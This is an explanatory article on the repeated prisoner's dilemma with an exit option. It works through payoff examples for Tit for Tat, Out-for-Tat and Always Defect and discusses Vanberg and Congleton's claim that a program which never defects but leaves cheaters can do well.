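# Opting out in repeated games: when the ability to leave protects cooperators from defectors

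## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and what it means to opt out

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. Economists, biologists and political scientists now use the game as their standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties, mostly in its repeated version, where the same two players play many times.

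In most work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, neither player can leave. A cooperator matched with a defector can retaliate but must keep playing. Vanberg and Congleton (1992), in *Rationality, Morality, and Exit*, dropped this restriction and argued that a player who never defects, but ends the match when its partner does, can do well by its own interest. Whether that holds more widely depends a good deal on what "ending the match" involves, which differs between models.

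### A single round

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates the game with an exchange of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must decide whether to hand over their cap (cooperate) or keep it (defect). If Rose hands hers over, Bill does better to keep his, because he then has two. If she keeps hers, he still does better to keep his, because otherwise he has none. The same reasoning applies to Rose, so both keep their caps, although both would have preferred to swap.

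Four payoffs describe the game:

| What happens to the player | Symbol | Usual numbers | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator | T | 5 | b |
| Cooperates with a cooperator | R | 3 | b − c |
| Defects on a defector | P | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperates with a defector | S | 0 | −c |

A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. With the usual numbers, a player facing a cooperator gets 5 by defecting (T) and 3 by cooperating (R), while a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting (P) and 0 by cooperating (S). In a single round, defecting gives the higher payoff whatever a player believes the partner will do, but two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Most writers also require R to exceed the average of T and S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns defecting on each other.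 With the usual numbers, taking turns would give each player an average of 2.5 points a round.

The last column gives a simpler special case, the donation game. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b is larger than c, and a player who defects changes neither payoff. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's payoff by c whatever the partner does. The usual numbers do not define a donation game, because with them cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

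### Playing again with the same partner

Repetition alone does not support cooperation if both players know which round is the last. Both defect in that round because their choices can no longer affect later rounds. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. This reasoning fails when the players cannot tell which round will be the last. Let δ, the continuation probability, be the chance that a pair whose members both want to stay is still together next round. If neither player chooses to leave, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds when δ is 0.9.

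A player can now make its later moves depend on what its partner did earlier. The best-known rule of this kind is Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the partner plays Tit for Tat. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 points in each of ten rounds, or 30 in total. A player who always defects can expect 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 14 in total. The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved in 1981 that no strategy does better against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat itself once δ exceeds both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). Above the first threshold, constant defection does worse against Tit for Tat than cooperation does. Above the second, so does alternating between defection and cooperation. The thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3 for the usual payoffs, and both equal c/b in the donation game.

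The theorem covers only matches against Tit for Tat, but a real player does not know which strategy it will face. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes a computer tournament that Axelrod held to find a good all-round strategy. Game theorists submitted fourteen programs, and each played 200-move matches against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200. Tit for Tat, the shortest entry, won with an average of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning that they never defected first (Axelrod ignored defections in the last couple of moves), and the best of the others averaged only 401. Tit for Tat also won a second tournament, which had 62 entries and matches of uncertain length.

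It is unclear how much of this success came from Tit for Tat itself and how much from the programs it played against. Axelrod found that a more forgiving program, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the same matches as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Over all possible groupings, Tit for Tat won 11 percent of the contests, and the runner-up from the original tournament won 30 percent. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s programs running again and reproduced Tit for Tat's win in the second tournament, but found that the original set of entrants had suited it especially well.

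Axelrod deliberately tied each program to its partner for the whole match, which matters more here than who won. He assumed that no player can eliminate the other or "run away from the interaction". He knew that real relationships end, because people move away, change jobs, die or go bankrupt. But in his model such endings only make future rounds count for less, and players cannot choose them.

This leaves a player with one way to answer a defection, which is to defect in turn, and that can hurt both sides for a long time. One entry in the first tournament, Joss, played Tit for Tat but also defected without provocation after one in ten of its partner's cooperative moves. Against Tit for Tat, its first unprovoked defection came on move six. Tit for Tat defected in reply, Joss did the same, and the two kept taking turns defecting. A second unprovoked defection on move 25 started another cycle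 of retaliation, after which both programs, unable to leave the game, defected on every remaining move. They finished with 241 and 236 points, when cooperation would have brought each of them 600.

Exploitation here means a defector's gain at the expense of a partner who cooperates. In repeated exploitation, the defector gains from the same partner again and again. For example, if Always Defect plays Always Cooperate for 200 rounds, it earns 5 points every round and wins 1,000 to 0. In single exploitation, the defector gains from each partner only once. If Always Defect plays Tit for Tat for 200 rounds, it earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each round after that, and wins 204 to 199. These single gains can still add up when a defector has many partners.

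### Four ways of opting out

A shopkeeper whose supplier has just delivered less than was ordered could respond in at least four ways that the tournament programs could not. Writers on the subject have called all of them opting out or exit.

The mildest way to opt out is to sit out a round. The player collects a fixed outside payoff, O, and still has the same partner in the next round. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sitting out is a third move beside cooperating and defecting. If either player chooses it, both get O, which lies between P, the payoff for mutual defection, and R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With the usual numbers, O might be 2. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had in mind cases such as a baboon that grooms itself when it could trade grooming with another.

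The shopkeeper might instead give up the trade altogether. This differs from sitting out a round because the player ends the match for good and gets no replacement partner. The player forgoes any gains or losses from the remaining rounds and receives only an outside payoff, which in some models is zero.

A third possibility is to drop the supplier and take whoever turns up next. The player enters the partner pool, the players without a partner who are about to be matched at random. Schuessler (1989), in *Exit Threats and Cooperation under Anonymity*, built a model of this kind to represent a large, anonymous society. In it, strategies have no memory, players have no reputations, and nobody can trace a defector who has moved on. The EdK-Group (2000), in *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, likewise gave each player who leaves a new partner, and neither knows the other's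 past. A cheating supplier can also drop the shopkeeper just as easily.

Finally, the shopkeeper might stop buying from that one supplier and keep dealing with the others. To refuse a known partner, a player must recognise individuals and remember, or hear from somebody, how they behaved. The simulated players in *Leaving the Prison* make two linked choices, how to play and whom to play with. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, Axelrod (2000) reviewed the work on exit and distinguished this preferential selection of partners from random selection. He was right to do so, because a player who can choose has information that a player drawing from a pool lacks.

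A player can leave its current partner either to take an outside payoff or to meet someone new, so the word "leaving" needs a qualifier every time. Some models combine the two by making a player who leaves wait for its next match, receiving an outside payoff until it meets a stranger.

### Equilibrium, invasion and spread

Researchers judge strategies in such games by a few standard tests, and one small example is enough to show them. Keep δ at 0.9 and the usual payoffs, let nobody leave, and allow only Tit for Tat and Always Defect. A player's expected total over a match is then:

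| | Partner plays Tit for Tat | Partner plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Player uses Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Player uses Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Two players using Tit for Tat are in a Nash equilibrium. Switching to Always Defect would cut a player's total from 30 to 14, and since 0.9 is above the 2/3 threshold, no other strategy does better than 30. Two players using Always Defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, because cooperating with a partner who always defects only lowers a player's total. The concept therefore excludes some outcomes but doesn't always single out one, and here mutual cooperation gives each player three times as much as mutual defection.

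Biologists also ask whether a strategy can invade a population. Everyone uses the same strategy except one newcomer, the mutant, which can invade if it earns more than the residents. Always Defect cannot invade a population of Tit for Tat, because the mutant earns 14 points while the residents earn 30. A lone Tit for Tat player cannot invade a population of Always Defect either, because it earns 9 while the residents earn 10. An Always Cooperate player in a population of Tit for Tat earns the same 30 points as the residents, so payoffs neither favour it nor remove it, and its numbers can drift upwards by chance. A defector earns 50 points from each Always Cooperate player it meets, so a population that resists Always Defect today may not resist it after enough drift.

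The replicator dynamic uses these comparisons to describe how a population changes over time. Strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, and those that earn less become rarer. In a simple version, a strategy's next share is its present share times its own payoff divided by the average payoff. Suppose the population is 20 percent Tit for Tat and 80 percent Always Defect, paired at random. Tit for Tat earns 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 9 = 13.2, Always Defect earns 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.8, and the average is 11.28. The share of Tit for Tat rises to about 23 percent in the next generation and 28 percent in the one after, and keeps rising. If Tit for Tat starts below 1 in 17, a little under 6 percent, it dies out instead. The players don't have to calculate anything, because the growth can represent offspring or people copying whoever seems to be doing well.

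Other rules of change can alter the result. The EdK-Group had the lowest-scoring tenth of players switch to a strategy picked at random. Axelrod objected that a strategy that always scores slightly below average thrives under this rule because it never falls into the bottom tenth, but eventually disappears under the replicator dynamic.

The example also relies on all matches lasting ten rounds on average, which makes the total payoff per match a fair measure of success. This fails once players can leave, because a player who ends matches early has shorter matches but starts more of them, and may spend rounds between them without a partner. We should then compare players' average payoff per round over their whole lives, including the rounds without a partner.

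## How leaving limits what a defector can take

A defector gains from a partner only while that partner keeps cooperating. A player who can leave need not keep cooperating with a defector, and so, the argument goes, nobody can exploit it. Vanberg and Congleton drew a moral point from this, that a player who follows their strategy, which they called the "moral program", protects itself without having to defect on anyone.

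A strategy that cooperates until the partner defects, then leaves, is usually called Out-for-Tat. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) defines it slightly differently, as a rule that keeps a pair together if and only if both players cooperated. Players choose their moves separately from this rule. The difference matters only when a player has itself defected and its partner would have stayed.

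### One match against a defector

In a ten-round match against Always Defect, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player may leave after any round. Both partners then collect the outside payoff O in every remaining round, and neither finds a new partner.

Always Cooperate scores nothing in ten rounds, while the defector takes 50 points. Tit for Tat loses only the first round and finishes behind, 9 to 14. Out-for-Tat also gets nothing in the first round, but then it leaves, and both players collect O in each of the remaining nine rounds. It loses 9 to 14 if O is 1, the same as the payoff for mutual defection, and 18 to 23 if O is 2.

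Leaving therefore prevents repeated exploitation but not exploitation in the first round, so the claim that it precludes exploitation is only partly true. Out-for-Tat finishes 5 points behind the defector whatever the value of O, because the defector gets T and the leaver gets S in the first round, and both get the same payoff afterwards. Anyone who starts by cooperating with strangers runs this risk.

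Tit for Tat also limits what a constant defector can take, and when the outside payoff O is 1, it scores the same as leaving. Leaving does better only if O is higher than the payoff from mutual defection. Even then, the defector benefits too. When O rises from 1 to 2, the leaver and the defector each gain 9 points.

Leaving has one clear advantage over Tit for Tat. A player who defects on Tit for Tat every other round can score more than a steady cooperator would in a short match, which is why Axelrod's theorem needed its second threshold. The same player gets 5 only once against Out-for-Tat, which then leaves and ends the match. If the match has no fixed end and continues with probability δ, steady cooperation with Out-for-Tat beats defecting when δ exceeds (T − R)/(T − O). This threshold is 1/2 when O = 1, compared with 2/3 for Tit for Tat.

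Subtler ways of taking an unequal share also become harder. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' payoffs, whatever the partner does. Kangas (2026), in *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, proved that with the usual payoffs, and nothing to earn after the match, no player can force such a relation if the partner can end the match after any round. The partner can leave before later rounds balance the earlier ones.

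### Totals over many partners

Out-for-Tat never outscores its partner within a match. Like Tit for Tat, it can score higher overall only because it earns 30 points with every partner who cooperates, while a defector earns much less with the same partner.

How much less depends on the length of the match and on O. Over n rounds with an Out-for-Tat player, steady cooperation brings nR. Defecting in the first round brings T once and O in the remaining n − 1 rounds. Defecting pays less only if

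nR > T + (n − 1)O,

or, rearranged, if n is greater than (T − O)/(R − O). In ten rounds, cooperation brings 30 points and defection brings 14 when O is 1, or 23 when O is 2.

When O is 1, two rounds are too few for Out-for-Tat to beat defection. Against an Out-for-Tat player, cooperating earns 3 + 3 = 6 points and defecting earns 5 + 1 = 6. Against a defector, another defector earns 2 points and an Out-for-Tat player earns only 1, so Out-for-Tat falls behind in any mixture of the two. Over three rounds, an Out-for-Tat player earns 9 points against another Out-for-Tat player, while a defector earns 7, and Out-for-Tat does better overall if more than a third of the players use it. When O is 2, a defector also earns 9 points against an Out-for-Tat player over three rounds, so the two strategies tie in that matchup.

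In a ten-round match with O at 1, Out-for-Tat earns 16 points more than Always Defect from each cooperator it meets (30 versus 14) and 1 point less from each defector (9 versus 10). If x is the share of cooperators in the field, Out-for-Tat outscores Always Defect when 16x > 1 − x, or x > 1/17. Tit for Tat has the same threshold because it earns the same scores.

When O is 2, the result depends on whether two defectors stay together. If they do, they earn 10 points each over the match. An Out-for-Tat player who meets a defector earns 18, so it does better than the defectors even if it is the only cooperator in the field. If two defectors instead leave each other after the first round, they earn 1 + 18 = 19 points each. Out-for-Tat is then 7 points ahead with each cooperator and 1 point behind with each defector, so the threshold is 1/8. It is more sensible to assume that defectors leave,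 because a self-interested player has no reason to take 1 point a round when 2 are available outside. A better outside payoff therefore makes it harder for cooperators to succeed if defectors also take advantage of it.

| Strategy | With its own kind | With a defector | Defector's score against it | Defector with defector | Share of cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 30 | 0 | 50 | 10 | never enough |
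| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | over 1/17 |
| Out-for-Tat, O = 0 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 10 | over 2/7 |
| Out-for-Tat, O = 1 | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | over 1/17 |
| Out-for-Tat, O = 2, defectors stay together | 30 | 18 | 23 | 10 | any |
| Out-for-Tat, O = 2, defectors leave each other | 30 | 18 | 23 | 19 | over 1/8 |

These low thresholds fit a more general result. Scholz and Ahn (2011), in *QUIT-for-TAT and the Endogenous Structure of Cooperation in Voluntary Dilemmas*, cite work by Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak showing that strategies that never defect first but punish defection need the smallest share of like-minded players to be sure of surviving. They also credit Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen with showing in 1989 that Out-for-Tat can support cooperation when leaving has a fixed value.

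A player who finds a new partner after leaving may suffer the first loss many times, but Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a limit on the total. Suppose that each new partner is cooperative with probability at least q, and that a player who leaves waits r rounds on average for a new partner and earns nothing meanwhile. The player then loses (r + 1)R − S with each defector, compared with steady cooperation, and needs on average no more than 1/q matches to find a cooperator. Over N rounds it can therefore expect at least NR − [(r + 1)R − S]/q. With the usual payoffs, a one-round wait and an even chance of meeting a cooperator, the expected loss is at most 12 points, however long the game lasts.

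The weak point is q, which may fall as the game goes on. Cooperators who have found each other stop looking for partners, so the players still looking may include a larger share of defectors than the population as a whole.

### What the argument needs

In the example, the cooperator notices the defection at once. If the cooperator takes d rounds to notice, the defector collects T in each of those rounds, and cooperating earns more than defecting only if nR > dT + (n − d)O. Over ten rounds with O at 1, a defector gains by defecting if it can hide for six rounds. With O at 2, four rounds are enough, since 4 × 5 + 6 × 2 = 32.

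Often a player can see only the results of a partner's move. In the game in *At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016), two partners each choose whether to put effort into a joint project and then learn only whether it succeeded. It succeeds 98 percent of the time if both make the effort and 50 percent of the time if only one does. A player who makes the effort and leaves at the first failure would stay with a shirker for two rounds on average, losing twice as much as in a single round. They would also leave a hard-working partner after one round in fifty.

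The penalty for leaving must also be small. Wilson and Wu mention legal costs, losses on the sale of jointly owned assets, and the damage that a divorce or dismissal does to someone's reputation. In the ten-round match with O at 2, leaving after the first round earns 9 points more than staying and defecting, so a penalty above 9 makes staying better. After a defection in round eight, only two rounds remain, so a penalty above 2 is enough. With O at 1, leaving has no advantage, so any penalty makes staying and defecting the better reply.

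The outside payoff, O, has to lie within a certain range. Wilson and Wu note that, in theory, players should never leave if leaving is worth less than mutual defection. If O is 0, an Out-for-Tat player who leaves Always Defect ends the ten rounds with nothing, when it could have stayed, defected and earned 9. It then needs more than 2/7 of the field to be cooperators, rather than 1/17. A partner who realizes this may doubt the threat to leave. O must also stay below (nR − T)/(n − 1), which is about 2.8 in the example. Above that, a player does better by defecting in the first round and then collecting the outside payoff than by cooperating for ten rounds, even if cooperation earns more per round than leaving.

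Within these limits, a lower outside payoff makes ejection worse for a player, so cooperation can survive in shorter matches. In *Quitting Strategies*, Geritz (2016) analysed the extreme case, in which a player has one match in its life and earns nothing after quitting. Cooperators who quit after receiving a bad payoff can then resist defectors if R/(1 − δ) > T. With the usual payoffs, δ only has to exceed 2/5, which corresponds to an average match of less than two rounds. But a population of defectors can also resist cooperators in this game, because P is greater than S.

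The match must be long enough and have no known last round. If the players know which round is last, cooperation unravels from that round backwards, as it does when nobody can leave. If O is 2, the players do not start, because only mutual defection remains, which gives 1 point a round, while staying out gives 2. Casas-Arce (2004), in *Layoffs and Quits in Repeated Games*, proved more generally that cooperation collapses in games of fixed length if players may quit and the outside payoff is higher than any equilibrium payoff of the single-round game.

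A poor outside payoff has the opposite effect if one side can dismiss and replace the other. In a three-round example by Casas-Arce, T, R, P and S are 6, 5, 2 and 1, and a dismissed player earns nothing. Call the players an employer and a worker. Both cooperate in the first round, only the worker cooperates in the second, and both defect in the third. The worker earns 5 + 1 + 2 = 8 this way, but would earn only 6 by defecting at the start and losing the job. The employer earns 13, but would earn only 10 by defecting at the start, because both would then defect in the remaining rounds. Without dismissal, both would defect in all three rounds. If the worker can quit and earn 4.5 a round elsewhere, the worker never takes the job.

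Leaving limits what a defector can take only if the ejected defector cannot quickly find a new victim. If it waits r rounds with no income, it earns T over r + 1 rounds, instead of the (r + 1)R it could have earned by staying with a cooperator. Defecting therefore loses when (r + 1)R > T. Mor and Rosenschein use this condition but print the inequality the wrong way round. With the usual payoffs (T = 5, R = 3), a wait of one round is enough, because the defector earns 5 points instead of 6. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues point out in *Repeated games with partner choice* (2024) that a player can earn T in every round by defecting and leaving if there is no wait and new partners know nothing of its past.

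In a small group whose members recognise each other, defectors run out of cooperators to exploit. Scholz and Ahn consider fourteen players who can each have several partners at once, with a points deduction that rises with the number of partners. Cooperators never deal again with anyone who has defected on them, so defectors can soon trade only with other defectors. A defector can then earn at most 60.4 points a round, while two cooperators who trade only with each other earn 75 each.

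### When a defection is a mistake

The defections discussed so far have all been deliberate. People also defect by accident, when they forget, misjudge or send the wrong parcel, and Out-for-Tat responds to an accident exactly as it does to an attempt to cheat.

Suppose that one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident in the first round of ten. The two then take turns defecting to the end, as Tit for Tat and Joss did. Together they earn 5 points a round instead of 6, so each finishes with 25 instead of 30. Two Out-for-Tat players separate after the accident. If O is 1, the player who defected ends with 14 points and the other with 9, so the pair loses 37 points, compared with 10 for the Tit for Tat pair. If O is 2, the Out-for-Tat pair loses 19. If the accident happens in round six, the Tit for Tat pair loses 5 points, and the Out-for-Tat pair loses 17 if O is 1 or 9 if O is 2.

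The usual payoffs make Tit for Tat look a little too good here, because taking turns at defecting is almost as good as cooperating. In the donation game, taking turns brings each player only half as much as cooperating, but that is still better than an outside payoff of zero.

If each player also defects by mistake once in a hundred moves, about one ten-round match in six between Out-for-Tat players ends early. Tit for Tat players stay together, but their mistakes keep setting off new rounds of retaliation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their long-run average as (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25 points a round with the usual payoffs, however rare the mistakes are, as long as they sometimes happen. Two players choosing their moves by coin toss would earn the same. In a long enough match, then, separation would be the better outcome if the outside payoff were above 2.25.

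The comparison can also reverse if players who leave find new partners. Mor and Rosenschein suggest that opting out makes the game less vulnerable to mistakes, which is plausible in their model, where unpaired players meet again at random. If everyone is cooperative, an Out-for-Tat pair loses 1 point in the round when a mistake happens and 6 points for each round that both players spend waiting, or 7 points in total with a one-round wait. A Tit for Tat pair loses 1 point in every round to the end of the match, so leaving loses fewer points with ten rounds to go, but more with five.

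Forgiveness would avoid both losses. Wilson and Wu contrast leaving with the punishments people use inside a relationship, where couples argue and make up, and firms win back annoyed customers with discounts. Someone who has left for good cannot make up. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies games in which players take turns, and shows the same weakness in a strategy called Grim, which never cooperates again after one defection. When players make mistakes, Grim eventually defects for good, while a strategy that soon returns to cooperation recovers. The forgiving strategy did well unless cooperation was worth too little, in which case defectors could exploit it.

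The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a formula by Per Molander for the highest rate at which Tit for Tat can forgive defections without rewarding stingier players. With the usual payoffs, the formula gives one defection in three, not the 25 percent stated in the entry. An Out-for-Tat player could likewise overlook one defection and leave after the second. Always Defect would then take 10 points from it instead of 5, which is bearable. The greater danger is a partner who knows the rule, defects once and cooperates for the other nine rounds. That partner earns 32 points, 2 more than one who always cooperates, so a player who overlooks one defection from everyone should expect people to take advantage of it.

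A player can limit what a defector takes by judging a partner on its record over many rounds. Hruschka and Henrich (2006) studied players who choose their partners and sometimes make random errors. They found that successful cooperators remembered a partner's behaviour over a moderate stretch of time and accepted a fairly low standard of cooperation from it. Once these cooperators had enough partners, they tended to defect on strangers.

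## Vanberg and Congleton's tournament with an exit option

Vanberg and Congleton came to the exit option through moral philosophy. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that people who care only about their own interests still have reason to accept moral limits on how they pursue them. James Buchanan, an economist who studied how people choose the rules they live under, discussed the project in an essay called *The Gauthier Enterprise* (1988). In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it does not seem rational to be moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the game is commonly read as a conflict between individual and group rationality.

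Gauthier's way out was to ask which disposition a rational person would choose to have. He compared two. A straightforward maximiser takes the highest payoff available at each turn, and a constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects on the rest. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser recognises a constrained one and passes for one itself. In every other meeting both defect. The average payoffs are then

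constrained: P + rp(R − P) − (1 − r)q(P − S)

straightforward: P + rq(T − P)

With the usual payoffs and equal numbers of the two types, constrained maximisers do better only if p is more than 2.5 times q. Gauthier thought people could read each other well enough for this, but many of his critics doubted it.

A player that can leave needs to know much less about strangers. It needs to see only what its partner did in the last round, and finding out that a partner defects takes one bad round.

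### Judging programs instead of choices

Vanberg and Congleton argued that ordinary ideas of rationality and morality are compatible under two assumptions. The first is that morality is a general disposition, or program, and that we judge whether it is rational by comparing it with other programs. The second is that players of the repeated game can exit.

Under the first assumption, we judge the rationality of whole programs rather than single choices. Suppose two players have cooperated for nine rounds and know that the tenth is the last. Cooperating again earns a player 2 points less than defecting (3 instead of 5) and brings no later benefit, so it is irrational as a single choice. Vanberg and Congleton would compare the score of the program that made this choice, over all its matches, with the scores of other programs over theirs.

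Choosing programs instead of single moves doesn't automatically protect the honest player, because "be honest until the last round" is also a program. Over ten rounds against a player who cooperates until its partner defects, it earns 32 points, while steady honesty earns 30. Against its own kind it earns 28, while steady honesty earns 27. So if both players know the length of the match, cooperating for nine rounds earns more than cooperating for all ten against either opponent. Choosing programs helps morality only when the available programs don't include one that cooperates until defection can no longer be punished.

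The move raises a deeper worry. McClennen (1993), in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, pointed out that rules cannot be real constraints under the standard theory of rational choice, which judges acts by their consequences. A person who accepts the theory can treat a rule only as a "maxim", a rough guide to drop whenever dropping it gives a better result. So even if the best program to have is an honest one, under the theory its owner should still cheat in round ten. McClennen added that people who reason this way have to settle for a second-best outcome. One can take that as a reason to distrust the theory, as Gauthier did, or as an unwelcome fact about rational people.

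Another reply is that deciding afresh in every round takes time. Mor and Rosenschein analyzed a game with no exit and a known length, in which each comparison takes a player one tick of the clock. Suppose both play Grim and treat a pause as a defection. To defect only in the last round, a player has to keep checking which round it is. The check takes a tick, which the partner sees as a pause and answers by defecting from then on. Cooperating to the end is then an equilibrium as long as R is above zero, even though both players know when the game ends. This gives a self-interested player a reason to follow a simple program, at least where checking is slow, but the reason seems weak for a person who can easily check the date.

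### Why the moral program needs an exit

If players can only cooperate or defect, the only program that never defects is Always Cooperate, and a constant defector exploits it in every round. Players whose morality forbids cheating even those who cheat therefore have no defence in the ordinary repeated game. Anyone who wants to show that such a morality benefits its followers has to change the rules of the game.

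With an exit option, a program can respond to defection by leaving, without ever defecting itself, as the moral program, or Out-for-Tat, does. Vanberg and Congleton ran this program against a variety of others, including Tit for Tat, in a simulation modelled on Axelrod's tournaments, and it was successful. Mor and Rosenschein cite this result as evidence that the program does better than Tit for Tat in tournaments of this type. Schuessler had already run a contest with exit in 1989, but in his contest players who left were matched with strangers.

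Neither Tit for Tat nor the moral program defects first, so they cooperate throughout their match and draw. The same happens when either meets Always Cooperate or any other program that never defects first. Any difference in their final scores must therefore come from matches against programs that do defect first, where Tit for Tat stays and retaliates while the moral program exits.

A small example, which is not a reconstruction of Vanberg and Congleton's tournament, shows how this works and how easily it can reverse. It uses the same ten-round matches as before, in which a player who exits gets O in each remaining round. The two opponents, Always Defect and Suspicious Tit for Tat, both defect in the first round, but Suspicious Tit for Tat then plays like ordinary Tit for Tat.

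| Opponent | Tit for Tat earns | Moral program earns, O = 1 | Moral program earns, O = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | 25 | 9 | 18 |

Against Always Defect, leaving does better than retaliating only when the outside payoff is above 1. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, retaliation works fairly well, because the two programs take turns defecting and Tit for Tat averages 2.5 points a round. The moral program leaves, even though this partner would have returned its cooperation, and ends up 7 points behind.

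If a field contains a copies of Always Defect and s copies of Suspicious Tit for Tat, and nobody else defects first, the moral program outscores Tit for Tat when

9a(O − 1) > s(25 − 9O).

When the exit payoff O is 1, the moral program never beats Tit for Tat. When O is 2, it ties with Tit for Tat if there are seven constant defectors for every nine suspicious players, and wins if there are more. When O is 2.5, one constant defector for every five suspicious players is enough. So the moral program's advantage over Tit for Tat is greatest when defectors won't change and players do tolerably well outside the match. Both conditions seem plausible, but neither follows from the idea of rationality or of morality.

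### Tullock's merchants

Gordon Tullock had connected the prisoner's dilemma with the choice of partners seven years earlier, in *Adam Smith and the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), which Vanberg and Congleton cite. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2015), he wrote that it is better to cooperate in a broad market with many alternatives, since otherwise "you may find you have no one to noncooperate with". He thought successful merchants had probably always known this, and that Smith had known it too. Smith told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more by looking like a cheat than he could gain by cheating. He thought ambassadors, who dealt with each other less often, were less honest.

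Vanberg and Congleton, like Tullock, rely on people refusing to go on dealing with a cheat. In Tullock's passage the customers' departure punishes the merchant, whereas Vanberg and Congleton ask how the customer fares, and whether somebody who only ever responds by leaving can prosper. A customer may escape a cheat with little loss and yet leave the cheat unpunished, free to find others.

It isn't clear that a broad market helps in the way Tullock thought. Suppose there are 30 merchants, each of whom remembers only their own dealings and never trades again with someone who cheated them. A cheat earns 5 points from each merchant once, 150 in all, and then has no one left to trade with. An honest trader earning 3 points a round needs 50 rounds to catch up. With 300 merchants, it takes 500 rounds. A larger market therefore keeps the cheat ahead for longer, unless victims warn others. If each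 victim warns one merchant whom the cheat has not yet met, the cheat runs out of partners after cheating 15 of the 30, and the honest trader catches up after 25 rounds.

In *Bemerkungen zur Minimalmoral* ("Remarks on Minimal Morality"), the Swiss-based economist Gebhard Kirchgässner (1996) observed that a reputation for keeping one's word helps in getting good contracts but gives no protection in one-off deals where neither side can learn about the other. Many such deals are still carried out honestly. He thought a modern market could not work without this honesty, since no contract covers every eventuality and people who expect to meet only opportunists will not sign. He pointed to reports from Albania in the early 1990s, where mutual distrust had kept voluntary exchange from getting going and people were short of food. If he is right, Tullock's market already depends on some of the honesty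 it is supposed to produce.

### The field of rivals

The choice of entrants can decide who wins a tournament. For example, a tournament could keep the ten-round matches and the outside payoff of 1, but enter one Always Defect, four Always Cooperates and five players that use either Tit for Tat or the moral program. Each program plays all the others and a copy of itself. Always Defect gets 50 points from each Always Cooperate, 14 from each of the five, and 10 from its copy, for a total of 280. The moral program gets 30 from each of its nine matches with cooperative partners and 9 from its match with Always Defect, for a total of 279, so Always Defect wins by one point.

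Replacing one Always Cooperate with another moral program lowers the defector's score to 244 and leaves the moral program's at 279. Keeping the original ten programs but leaving out matches against copies lets the defector win by 270 to 249, because a cooperator gains more from meeting itself than a defector does. These design decisions have little to do with how rational it is to be honest.

Tit for Tat also lost its lead when researchers changed the set of competing strategies. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, simulated mutation and selection in mixed populations of strategies that choose their moves partly by chance. Pavlov, which repeats its last move if it brought a good payoff and changes it if not, was unexpectedly successful. If players who exit can find new partners, the competitors also include the defect-and-leave player that Graser and colleagues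 describe. That player can exploit the moral program because the moral program cooperates from the first round.

The best reply to these objections is to let the mix of programs change over time, because programs that exploit weak entrants do well only while those entrants last. When Axelrod replayed his second tournament over many simulated generations, an entry named Harrington, which was good at exploiting naive programs, spread at first and then dwindled as those programs disappeared. Congleton and Vanberg (2001), in *Help, harm or avoid?*, did something similar for a three-person game with exit, and non-defecting programs still did well when players could imitate success. This answers the objection that the results depended on a lucky choice of entrants, but not the objection that some programs were left out, since imitation can spread only programs that are already there.

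Vanberg and Congleton claimed only that rationality and morality can be compatible under their assumptions, which is more modest than claiming that "honesty is the best policy". One field in which a program that never defects does well is enough to refute the view that defection is always in a player's self-interest, and simulation is a good way to find such a field.

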